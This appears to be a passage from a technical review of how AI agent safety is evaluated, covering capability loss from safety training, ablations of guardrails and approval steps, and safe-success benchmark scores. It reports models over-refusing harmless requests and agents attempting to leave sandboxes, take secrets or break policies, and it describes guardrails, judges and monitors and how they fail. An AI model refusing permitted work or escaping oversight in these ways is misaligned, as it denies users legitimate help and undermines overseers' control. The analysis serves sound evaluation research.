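Sun and colleagues conclude that their method effectively eliminates the capability loss from safety training. The average scores support this, but averaging obscures a drop in the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score, from 39.8% to 33.7%, because its general-knowledge score rose. The capability tests also don't measure needless refusals. The same model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from about 5% to 48%, or to 22% with extra training to reduce such refusals.

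The adjustment for conflicting changes explains only part of the result. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower in maths and 1.2 points lower in programming. Simpler reinforcement learning, with a single reward for safe answers, reduced the same model's average capability by only 3 to 4 points. The 31-point loss in *Safety Tax* is therefore a poor guide to how much capability a model must lose in safety training, though the models and benchmarks differ.

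*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data to encourage good behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares models from several organisations and finds that models with similar capability scores differ in safety. Within organisations, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with misalignment scores and +0.26 with jailbreak safety. These weak correlations don't suggest that more capable models must be less safe, but they also don't show how safety training affected any individual model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

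### Less restricted models on authorised security work

Safety training might lower performance more in security work, where a legitimate task can look like an attack. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared the official versions of four open models with third-party versions modified to refuse less. Each agent worked on 30 authorised tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The tasks involved finding planted flaws in small programs, checking whether an attacker could reach them, demonstrating them, verifying repairs and writing reports. Every version attempted each task five times, for 150 runs per version. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task without breaking the sandbox's rules. As a control, the agents also did 12 ordinary coding tasks.

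| Model | Security success, official | Security success, less restricted | Coding success, official | Coding success, less restricted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The less restricted Gemma models did much better on the security tasks, but refusals do not explain the gap. The official 31B model never refused. In one run, it read the right file but named the wrong function. Even when told that the work was authorised, it failed all 150 runs. David and Gervais had decided to attribute the gap to safety training only if ordinary coding showed no comparable gap, but Gemma's coding gap was even larger. The modified versions may simply have been better at this kind of agent work. In the Llama pair, the less restricted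 version failed to use its tools correctly in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official version.

David and Gervais measured one kind of risk by counting runs in which an agent tried to leave the sandbox, reach outside systems, take secrets or write reusable attack instructions. The less restricted Gemma 26B did so in 5.3% of security runs and the official version in none, so for this model success and risk rose together. The less restricted Gemma 31B had no unsafe runs, so its success rate rose without any measured increase in risk. Among the other less restricted versions, Llama took unsafe actions in 3.3% of runs and Qwen in none.

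But all 30 tasks were legitimate, so they could not measure the risk that refusals are mainly meant to reduce, that someone without authorisation will use the model for an attack. The comparison resembles testing the invoice agent with and without its approval step on genuine invoices only, where the step can cause delays but cannot prevent a wrong payment. David and Gervais do not claim that the less restricted models are safe to deploy, and they warn against merging success, refusals, unsafe actions and quality of evidence into one score. To measure the risk of misuse, they would have to pair each task with a similar request from someone who had no right to make it, and count how often each version of the model carried out that request.

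## Switching safety components off and measuring both quality and risk

An ablation can show what a safety component prevents if violations are possible in the tasks and the evaluators count them. Most ablations measure only how much performance falls without the component, and by that measure a working safety component can look useless or even harmful.

### What an ordinary ablation measures

Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, describe an AI agent that runs ablations on models of how cells respond to genetic changes. They define the effect of a component cᵢ in a system C as

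Δᵢ = f(C) − f(C without cᵢ)

Here f is a single performance score. A component's importance is the absolute value of Δᵢ, and the component is "critical" if removing it changes the score by at least 5%.

For the invoice agent, let f be the completion rate. Going from B to C removes the invoice checker, so the checker's effect is 85 − 88 = −3 points. This is smaller in size than the threshold of 4.25 points (5% of 85), so the checker is not critical, and the minus sign suggests that the agent is better off without it. But without the checker, violations rise from 6% to 15%. The approval step has an effect of 78 − 85 = −7 points, which makes it critical, but only because it delays so many invoices. A component that prevented every wrong payment and delayed nothing would have an effect of zero, so it would not count as critical.

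The formula suits the cell models because the researchers care about predictive accuracy. It fails when f doesn't measure what the component is meant to do. Automating the ablation could make this worse. AblateCell favours experiments with a large Δᵢ relative to the computation they require, so it would soon stop testing a safety component that had no effect on the score.

### Measuring both differences

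The solution is to measure the change in quality and the change in risk in the same experiment:

1. Choose tasks that include situations the component is meant to catch, and fix the random seeds and the budget for time, money and steps.
2. Run every task with the component on and again with it off, in a sandbox where a violation does no real damage.
3. Score each run for quality and for violations, with the same graders in both conditions, and log every action that a check blocked.
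4. Calculate how much the removal changed quality and how much it changed risk, with an interval around each.

Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the intervals narrower. Suppose the invoice agent completes 90 of 1,000 invoices only when the approval step is off, and 20 only when it is on. Removing the step then raises completion by (90 − 20)/1,000, or 7 points. With b and c for the two counts and n for the number of tasks, the standard error is

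√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is about 1 point, so the 95% interval runs from 5 to 9 points. Using different invoices in each condition would widen it to 3.6 to 10.4 points. If 55 invoices lead to a violation only with the approval step off and 5 only with it on, switching the step off raises the violation rate by 5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.5. Both increases are clearly above zero, so the approval step lowers quality but also reduces violations.

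Pairing also reveals harm that a net figure hides. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared 300 runs of a coding agent, with and without a set of 15 learned guardrails. Reviewers found that the guardrails made 129 runs safer but introduced unsafe behaviour in 7 runs. The agent also lost legitimate work in 55 runs, often because it gave up after a guardrail stopped it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since an agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task. Running the unguarded agent twice on each task would show how many differences to expect from chance alone.

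Blocked attempts matter because a low violation rate can depend entirely on the checks that stop them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one condition Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but only 41% took effect because the environment blocked the rest. A developer who saw only the 41% would underestimate what could happen without those blocks.

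### Components that back each other up

Removing one component at a time can make two components look unnecessary even when the system needs at least one of them. Suppose an agent that answers customers' emails tries to send account details to the wrong person in 10% of runs, and a content filter and a recipient check each independently catch 99% of these emails.

| Content filter | Recipient check | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation |
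|---|---|---:|---:|
| On | On | 80% | 0.001% |
| Off | On | 82% | 0.1% |
| On | Off | 82% | 0.1% |
| Off | Off | 84% | 10% |

Removing either component alone raises completion by 2 points and the violation rate by only 0.1 points. If the team removes both components because of these results, the violation rate rises to 10%. OpenAI's training changes for GPT-4o failed in a similar way, since changes that looked beneficial individually did harm when combined.

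The *interaction* measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = R(both off) − R(filter off) − R(recipient check off) + R(both on)

Here it is 10 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.001, or about 9.8 percentage points. For completion, the same formula gives 84 − 82 − 82 + 80 = 0, so the problem does not show up in the quality scores.

Testing every combination takes much longer as components are added. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, which would take 85 days of continuous testing at the two hours per configuration that Sengupta and Wang needed. Testing only the full system, each single removal and each pair takes 56 configurations, but it can miss a case in which three components back each other up. A quicker precaution is to repeat the ablation after every removal. In the email example, this would show that the second removal raises violations from 0.1%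 to 10%.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for power-grid control rooms with two of its components switched on or off in all four combinations. The assistant's language model chooses analyses to run on a simulation of the Greek transmission network. One component condenses the results into a summary for the model. The other checks the model's answer and, if its numbers don't come from the results in the required form, replaces it with a standard report. The assistant attempted 44 numerical tasks three times with each combination.

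| Summaries | Answer check | Tasks completed, of 132 | Answers with an unsupported number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| On | On | 119 | 0 |
| Off | On | 113 | 0 |
| On | Off | 120 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 106 | 9 |

Removing only the answer check gains one completed task and lets one unsupported number through, so the check looks almost redundant. But without summaries the model writes more unsupported numbers, and only the answer check stops them from reaching the operator. Removing both components makes the assistant worse on both measures, with an interaction of 8 more runs with unsupported numbers and 8 fewer completed tasks than the sum of the separate effects. The 132 runs are weaker evidence than 132 independent runs would be, because the model ran with reduced randomness and repeated runs of a task tend to give similar answers. The nine bad answers could come from as few as three tasks.

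The same study also switched off individual controls. Without the approval gate, the assistant carried out all 45 actions that needed an operator's permission. This confirms that the gate had been preventing unapproved actions. But these actions counted as violations because they lacked permission, so the result doesn't show how many an operator would have refused or how many would have done harm.

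### When removing checks raises both quality and risk

The invoice agent completes more tasks but also makes more wrong payments without its checks. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, report a similar pattern for a simulated robot arm that regularly receives new versions of its skills. They compared never upgrading, installing every new version immediately, and checking each version before installing it. The checks include sandbox tests and a "shadow" trial, in which the new version processes live inputs without controlling the robot. If an installed version later misbehaves, the system can return to the previous one. The table shows averages over 15 random seeds after six rounds of upgrades.

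| Measure | No upgrades | Unchecked upgrades | Checked upgrades |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is an installed version that leads to unsafe behaviour. Unchecked upgrading had slightly higher task success than checked upgrading but admitted every unsafe candidate. The 60% figure provides little evidence about ordinary upgrades, because Qin and colleagues deliberately made 8 of the 14 candidates for each skill faulty. It does show that a large difference in risk can accompany a small difference in success.

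The checks' effect on success is uncertain. With 15 paired observations, the difference in success has a p-value of 0.094, so if the checks had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6. Qin and colleagues calculate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to detect a gap of this size reliably, and rightly treat the result as consistent with a real reduction in success.

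On average, unchecked upgrades raised success by 7.4 points over no upgrades, and checked upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support the paper's claim that checked upgrading keeps most of the benefit of upgrading, though with so few seeds, the true share could be much higher or lower.

A second analysis removed one stage of the checks at a time. Without the shadow trial, success fell only from 67.7% to 67.2%, but unsafe activations rose from 0% to 6.2%. No single removal raised success, but removing the whole process raised it to 72.9%, so the one-at-a-time results would have been a poor guide to the effect of removing everything. Most of these figures are estimates. Qin and colleagues used the full system's records to calculate what would have happened, then reran two of the variants on five seeds and found differences of less than 2 points. The calculation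 cannot account for changes in behaviour that removing a stage would cause.

How much a constraint lowers quality also depends on how the system enforces it. In *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that approve payments, adjust salaries or release software. An unconstrained planner maximised the agents' utility, a score for how useful their actions are. A rule engine rejected any plan that broke company policy. The paper's own planner, CAMCO, replaces each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. If the total risk is still too high, it raises a penalty on risk and has the agents make new proposals.

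| Scenario | Planner | Policy violations | Risk as a multiple of the limit | No acceptable plan found | Utility retained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments | Unconstrained | 23.4% | 1.42 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Payments | Rule engine | 0.0% | 0.65 | 12.8% | 71.3% |
| Payments | CAMCO | 0.0% | 0.68 | 1.2% | 96.8% |
| Salaries | Unconstrained | 18.6% | 1.28 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Salaries | Rule engine | 0.0% | 0.58 | 8.4% | 74.6% |
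| Salaries | CAMCO | 0.0% | 0.72 | 0.8% | 94.2% |
| Software | Unconstrained | 31.2% | 1.67 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Software | Rule engine | 0.0% | 0.52 | 18.6% | 65.8% |
| Software | CAMCO | 0.0% | 0.74 | 2.0% | 92.1% |

Utility is measured relative to the unconstrained planner, which therefore retains 100%. In the payments scenario, the rule engine loses 28.7 points of utility and CAMCO loses 3.2, although neither breaks a policy. An ablation that removed the rule engine would make the utility loss from compliance look about nine times as large as it has to be. A developer who finds that a safety component reduces utility should therefore try a better version before removing it.

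These results come from a simulation, and CAMCO plans with the same risk formula that the evaluation uses to score it. In a real company, that formula could be wrong. Pasupuleti and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the agents' separate risks may underestimate the danger when one agent's mistake makes another's worse.

### When removing a check gains nothing

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that repairs faults in an online ticket service made up of 41 small programs. For each fault, the system can attempt a repair, wait for more evidence, do nothing, or pass the problem to an engineer. The paper's main measure of failure is the *false remediation rate*, which is how often the system attempts a repair that fails or makes things worse.

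A risk filter estimates how many services a repair could disrupt, how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain the system is about the outcome. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on any of these. In one case, the payment service had lost its network connection, and the repair with the highest score was a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The filter scored the restart at 0.59 for irreversibility, above the limit of 0.55, so the system chose a gentler repair, which fixed the problem in 52 seconds.

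Removing the filter raised the false remediation rate from 11.2% to 20.1%, an increase of 79%, and lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 73.1%. On these figures, the filter involves no trade-off between risk and success, so even a team that looked only at success would have kept it.

But removing the filter also cut the share of decisions the system passed to engineers from 36.5% to 3.8%. A problem that an engineer fixes counts as a success, and a system that carries out fewer repairs has fewer chances to get one wrong. Some of the filter's apparent benefit may therefore come from the engineers' work.

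To separate the two effects, Dai and colleagues adjusted several methods so that each escalated about 34% of decisions. At that rate, their full system succeeded 78.4% of the time, with 11.4% false remediation. The four alternatives succeeded 76.2% to 77.1% of the time, with 13.8% to 14.8% false remediation. This is good evidence that the full system makes better use of the same amount of human help. The comparison omits the version without the risk filter, so the filter's own contribution at an equal escalation rate is unknown. The full system also slightly exceeded the 10% risk budget that Dai and colleagues had set.

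Checks on an agent's tool calls can also cause little or no loss of quality. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested symbolic guardrails, which enforce precise rules without relying on the model's judgement. Agents without guardrails broke rules the guardrails could enforce in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. Adding the guardrails made such violations impossible by construction, and average task performance was higher on every set of tasks. Several of those gains were small enough to be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that the guardrails did not noticeably reduce performance.

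*RAIL Guard* (2026) found something similar in 6,400 runs with four models. Its guardrails for tool calls raised safety from 89.4% to 92.9%, while task completion stayed between 34% and 38%. The agents failed most tasks under every condition, which left less room for a guardrail to visibly reduce completion. In a separate experiment, correcting the text of unsafe answers reduced usefulness by 22.3%. How much a safety check reduces usefulness can thus depend on where in the system it sits.

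### The same model in different harnesses

The components around a safety check also affect how safely a model behaves. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran each of three models in a shared harness, OpenClaw, and in the harness provided by the model's developer. They gave scores from 0 to 1 for task completion and for how well the agents kept to limits on tools, resources and information.

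| Model | Change of harness | Task completion | Keeping to limits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw to Codex | 0.66 to 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw to Claude Code | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw to Claude Code | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

All three models completed more tasks in their developer's harness, but GPT-5.4 became less safe while the Claude models became safer. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's violations to the larger number of actions it took in Codex. The harnesses differ in many ways, so the experiment can't isolate the component responsible. It does show that GPT-5.4's safety score in one harness is a poor estimate of its safety in another.

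*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, with 60,112 scored answers from six models. The questions covered social bias, common falsehoods, whether to refuse a request, and whether to agree with a user's opinion. The models answered directly or through one of three harnesses. In a ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In a multi-agent harness, a critic reviews the first answer for safety and accuracy. A map-reduce harness splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

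Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, but Gringras had decided in advance that differences within 2 points were too small to matter. Surprisingly, the critic did not raise the average even though it is a safety component. It improved truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to flattery by 2.1, which implies that it lost several points on the bias questions.

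Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points, to 68.6%, but some of this drop may come from how the test presented the questions. Most were multiple-choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. In a separate experiment with matched questions, changing from multiple choice to open answers altered safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different graders. Switching a component on or off may change the question the agent answers, and the ablation then measures the effect of that change as well as the effect of the component.

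The same component also had opposite effects on some models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 18.8 points safer. A team that replaces its model should therefore repeat its ablations, since a component that helped the old model may harm the new one.

### Guardrails that try to predict harm

Some guardrails use a language model to forecast an action's consequences and block the action if the forecast looks dangerous. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such guardrails in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four models on the office-style tasks from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* and on simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agent could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In another, a gate blocked actions with bad forecasts and made the agent try again. The table compares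 results with the gate to results without forecasts. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figure is the share of runs that finished the task and passed every safety check.

| Model | Office safety | Office completion | Household safe success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 to 85.1 | 83.6 to 82.4 | 23.0% to 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 to 72.2 | 88.1 to 88.2 | 20.4% to 33.0% |
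| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 to 74.5 | 85.7 to 77.3 | 28.3% to 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 to 78.3 | 89.8 to 85.2 | 27.5% to 26.0% |

On the office tasks, the gate made all four agents safer, but three of them completed less. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The household figure counts a run as unsuccessful if the checks were inconclusive, which makes small changes hard to interpret. Without those runs, GPT-5.6-Terra improves slightly, from 29.4% to 31.6%. Using the gate also took about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks.

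Optional forecasts helped less. They lowered office safety for Qwen and GLM and raised it by less than 3 points for Gemini and GPT. The agents asked for a forecast in only 25% to 47% of office runs. When they did, they usually changed their action, but the new action was seldom safer. The forecasts were also unreliable, and several models missed many more of the dangerous actions when predicting further ahead.

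Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the gate's benefit came from its forecasts. They kept the gate for Qwen but replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text. Office safety rose by another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1, the highest of these three versions, and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done, like the invoice agent in configuration D, has few opportunities to break a rule.

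In an ordinary on/off ablation, the whole safety gain would have appeared to come from the forecasts. Developers can avoid this mistake by adding a third condition, in which the component still interrupts the agent but its judgements carry no information, like a placebo in a medical trial. If the agent is just as safe in that condition, the component's judgement adds nothing, and a simple delay or a limit on the number of actions might work as well.

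## Scores that count only safe successes

An ablation that measures both quality and risk gives two figures for each configuration. Many benchmarks now combine them into a safe-success rate, the share of runs that complete the task without any violation. A run gets no credit if it completes the task by breaking a rule or avoids violations by doing nothing.

### Computing the rate

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this measure "completion under policy". For each task t, it is

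CuPₜ = Cₜ × 1[no violations in t]

For each task t, CuPₜ is the product of two factors. The first, Cₜ, is 1 if the agent passed every success check and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 otherwise. The safe-success rate is the average of CuPₜ over all tasks.

The two factors need different evidence. An evaluator can often judge completion from the final state, for instance by checking whether the books show an invoice as settled, but finding violations requires a log of every action. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong account, notices, recalls the money and pays the right one. The books are correct at the end, so Cₜ is 1, but the log contains a wrong payment, so the run scores 0.

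Every run belongs to one of four groups. For the invoice agent, the 1,000 runs of each configuration divide as follows:

| Configuration | Completed, no violation | Completed, violation | Not completed, no violation | Not completed, violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: all checks on | 775 | 5 | 215 | 5 |
| B: approval step removed | 800 | 50 | 140 | 10 |
| C: approval step and invoice checker removed | 740 | 140 | 110 | 10 |
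| D: stops whenever unsure | 397 | 3 | 599 | 1 |
| E: approval only above a set amount | 770 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

The safe-success rate uses only the first column of figures and gives all the other runs zero.

### Why separate rates are not enough

A reader who knows the completion rate q and the violation rate v can't work out the safe-success rate S, because it depends on how often the two happen in the same run. That overlap is at most the smaller of q and v. It is at least q + v − 1, because completed runs and runs with violations have to overlap if together they add up to more than 100%. Since S is q minus the overlap,

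max(0, q − v) ≤ S ≤ min(q, 1 − v)

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks and break rules in 20% of runs. The first breaks rules only in runs it fails to complete, so its safe-success rate is 80%. The second breaks rules only in runs it completes, so a quarter of its completed runs involve a violation and its safe-success rate is 60%.

The bounds are narrow when violations are rare. They are 77% and 78% for A, but 73% and 85% for C. C's actual figure, 74%, is near the lower bound because most of its wrong payments also settled the invoice.

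### Web agents under written policies

ST-WebAgentBench has 375 tasks on three websites, where agents manage software projects, an online shop and customer records. The tasks come with 3,057 rules in all. For example, an agent may have to ask before it deletes a record, or keep a new code repository private even if the user wants it public. The agent sees the rules at every step.

Levy and colleagues tested three open agents, all built on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation.

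| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completed tasks with a violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |

WebVoyager has the smallest gap between the two rates, but Levy and colleagues don't attribute this to greater caution, because the agent seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

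These figures make all three agents look more reliable than they are, because a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. When all three attempts had to be both successful and compliant, the rates were 5.0% for Agent Workflow Memory, 3.0% for WorkArena Legacy and 2.0% for WebVoyager.

Safe-success rates also depend on the number of rules. Completion hardly changed as tasks carried more rules, but completion under policy fell from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with five or more. Some decline is expected because each added rule is another one the agent can break. An agent that keeps each rule 95% of the time, independently, keeps all five rules 77% of the time and all twenty 36% of the time. Safe-success rates from benchmarks with different numbers of rules are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

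*HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares guardrails on the same benchmark. With no guardrail, the web agent had a compliance rate of 88.7% on the rules about user consent, but its completion under policy was only 3.4%. The paper's own guardrail raised compliance to 92.5% and completion under policy to 4.7%. A developer who saw only the compliance rates might think the agent was nearly ready to use.

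### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

ShellBench applies a similar test to current models. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) explains that the benchmark's 100 tasks come from patterns in more than 10 million interactions with AI agents. A typical task combines a request of about 43 words with a workspace of nearly 200 files, some of them outdated, contradictory or malicious. Ten tasks have code tests, and the other 90 have a total of 721 criteria, 381 of which concern safety. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

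The first results, in November 2026, covered 53,100 runs with twelve models and five harnesses. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), 26,151 runs met the correctness requirements, and 2,589 of those (9.9%) broke a safety requirement. Across all runs, 15.7% had at least one safety failure.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, have since extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 runs. They also published the joint counts:

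| | Met every safety criterion | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Met every correctness criterion | 36,301 | 4,560 |
| Failed a correctness criterion | 33,858 | 9,870 |

Another 11 runs had no clear verdict. The safe-success rate is 42.9%, compared with 48.3% for correctness alone. The separate rates (48.3% correct, 17.1% with a safety failure) would only place the safe-success rate between 31.3% and 48.3%. The joint counts also show that safety failures were twice as common in incorrect runs (22.6%) as in correct ones (11.2%).

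In one task, which resembles the invoice example, the agent reconciles freight charges and recommends what to pay. It fails a safety criterion if it recommends a duplicate payment, a wrong or inflated total, or a payment for May that includes June's charges. In November, 214 of 531 runs (40.3%) failed this criterion, as did 340 of 846 (40.2%) in the larger study. No money moved, and a person could still have rejected the recommendation.

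Other safety failures are omissions. In a planning task, 646 of 846 runs failed a criterion that required the plan to cover a child's pickup from school. An agent could fail this criterion by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria have no severity levels, so omitting the pickup counts the same as recommending that a company pay twice.

The correctness criteria can be just as strict. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 828 of 846 runs picked the right one, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files that supported its choice. A low safe-success rate may therefore have little to do with dangerous behaviour.

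### Errors in judging violations

A safe-success rate also depends on how the judge decides whether a rule was broken. ShellBench mostly uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as its judge. The model's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 89.9% of 278 decisions. On safety criteria, the annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 failures, so the judge may be too strict about safety, although 17 is a small sample. EconoTimes reports that when the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

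Small grading errors add up when a run must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its errors are independent, it would fail about 15% of flawless runs on a task with eight criteria.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied customer-service agents that could change airline and retail databases. A language-model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's comparison of final states only 56.2% of the time. In 11 runs, the agent made a prohibited change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of these runs, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed 6.

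A simple program that compared the changes the agent made with the changes it should have made caught all 11. This test favours the program somewhat, since the program is built to detect improper changes. It would miss a rude message or a leaked address. Still, when a rule concerns a recorded action, checking the log is probably more reliable than having a model read the conversation.

### All-or-nothing and partial credit

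Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, combine both kinds of check. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, including office work, video analysis and professional consultations, and it scores each run as

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Here α + β = 1, and robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors the evaluators inject. If the agent takes any forbidden action, safety becomes 0 and so does the whole score. Completion earns partial credit, so an agent that safely does half the work gets roughly half the score. When Ye and colleagues used an ordinary language-model judge to find violations, it missed 44% of those that their own combination of logs, rules and model judgements had detected.

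The zero is a severe penalty, but it can apply to only 86 of the 300 tasks, because the others have no rules about forbidden actions. An agent that broke a rule in 10% of those 86 tasks would score zero in fewer than 3% of all tasks, and a small improvement elsewhere could offset those zeros. The formula also sets robustness to 1 when no errors are injected, as in the main experiments, so an agent that did nothing would still receive β.

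*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu et al.) also multiplies the task score by a safety factor, but its factor falls gradually as violations become more frequent or severe. A run with a perfect task score and a safety factor of 0.8 scores 0.8, which beats a run with no violations and a task score of 0.75. The gradual factor preserves information about severity, but it lets a high task score compensate for violations, much as a weighted sum does.

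*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives no partial credit in its main score. A language model acts as the monitoring pilot in a simulated cockpit, where it reads instruments and sets controls during emergencies such as an engine failure. The 73 tasks include 259 safety constraints drawn from the handbooks of two light aircraft. Some forbid a setting throughout the emergency, some forbid one only under certain conditions, and others require a particular step early on. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a constraint. The run still fails if the model later undoes a dangerous action, and the simulator gives no warning when the model breaks a constraint.

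The twelve models completed 2,628 runs. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. The requirement to meet every goal accounted for most failures. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 achieved all the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but missed another goal. Only 20 runs failed purely because of a safety violation.

The cockpit tests produced 296 unsafe runs, but 276 of them also failed the task and would have scored zero anyway. If Yuan and colleagues had ignored safety, the overall success rate would have risen only from 39.0% to 39.7%, so comparing completion with safe success would miss nearly all of the violations. On ST-WebAgentBench, by contrast, ignoring the rules raises the average from 15.0% to 24.3%. The models in the cockpit tests had no handbook or checklist to consult, so some of their violations probably reflect missing information about a particular aircraft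 more than recklessness.

### When a violation costs no more than an unfinished task

For the invoice agent, B has the highest safe-success rate, with 800 clean completions against A's 775. B is a better choice than C, which has the highest completion rate. But B has violations in 60 runs, compared with 10 for A. Moving from A to B therefore adds 25 clean completions and 50 runs with a wrong payment.

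This happens because the metric scores a wrong payment and an unpaid invoice both as zero, although a wrong payment is much worse for most companies. If an unpaid invoice costs $50 and a wrong payment costs $500, A costs $16,000 over 1,000 runs and B costs $37,500.

The same flaw can affect how an agent behaves if developers train it on this score. Suppose the agent cannot match an invoice to a purchase order. If it stops and reports the problem, it scores 0. If it guesses, it has a 30% chance of paying correctly and a 70% chance of paying the wrong account, so its expected score is 0.3. The score favours guessing whenever a guess has any chance of success. After one wrong payment, the agent's score is already 0, so a second wrong payment does not lower it.

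Published results contain similar cases. Each pair of rows in the table compares two models with nearly the same safe-success rate on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Safe-success rate | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AeroCopilotBench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 0.5% |
| AeroCopilotBench | Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 9.6% |
| ShellBench | GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 9.5% |
| ShellBench | Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% |
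| ShellBench | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 37.0% | 26.0% |
| ShellBench | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% |

In the cockpit, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a safety constraint in 1 of its 219 runs and Qwen3.7-Max in 21, but a ranking by safe success puts them almost level. On ShellBench, Qwen 3.8 Flash ranks above Kimi K3.1 Pro even though its rate of safety failures is nearly twice as high.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 20.6% rate of safety failures is partly misleading, because in some harnesses the model often failed every criterion for a task, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that it delivered nothing. Without those runs, the rate falls to 15.8%, still well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 9.4%.

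Subtracting k points for every run with a violation would put A ahead of B when k is above 0.5, but k is another weight that someone has to choose. Only A and D meet a risk budget of 2%, and A has a much higher safe-success rate than D.

### Penalties that reward stopping early

A score can also keep counting violations after the first. The CARLA Leaderboard, which ranks self-driving software in a simulator, has used a driving score that multiplies the completed share of a route by a penalty for each infraction:

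driving score = route completion × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

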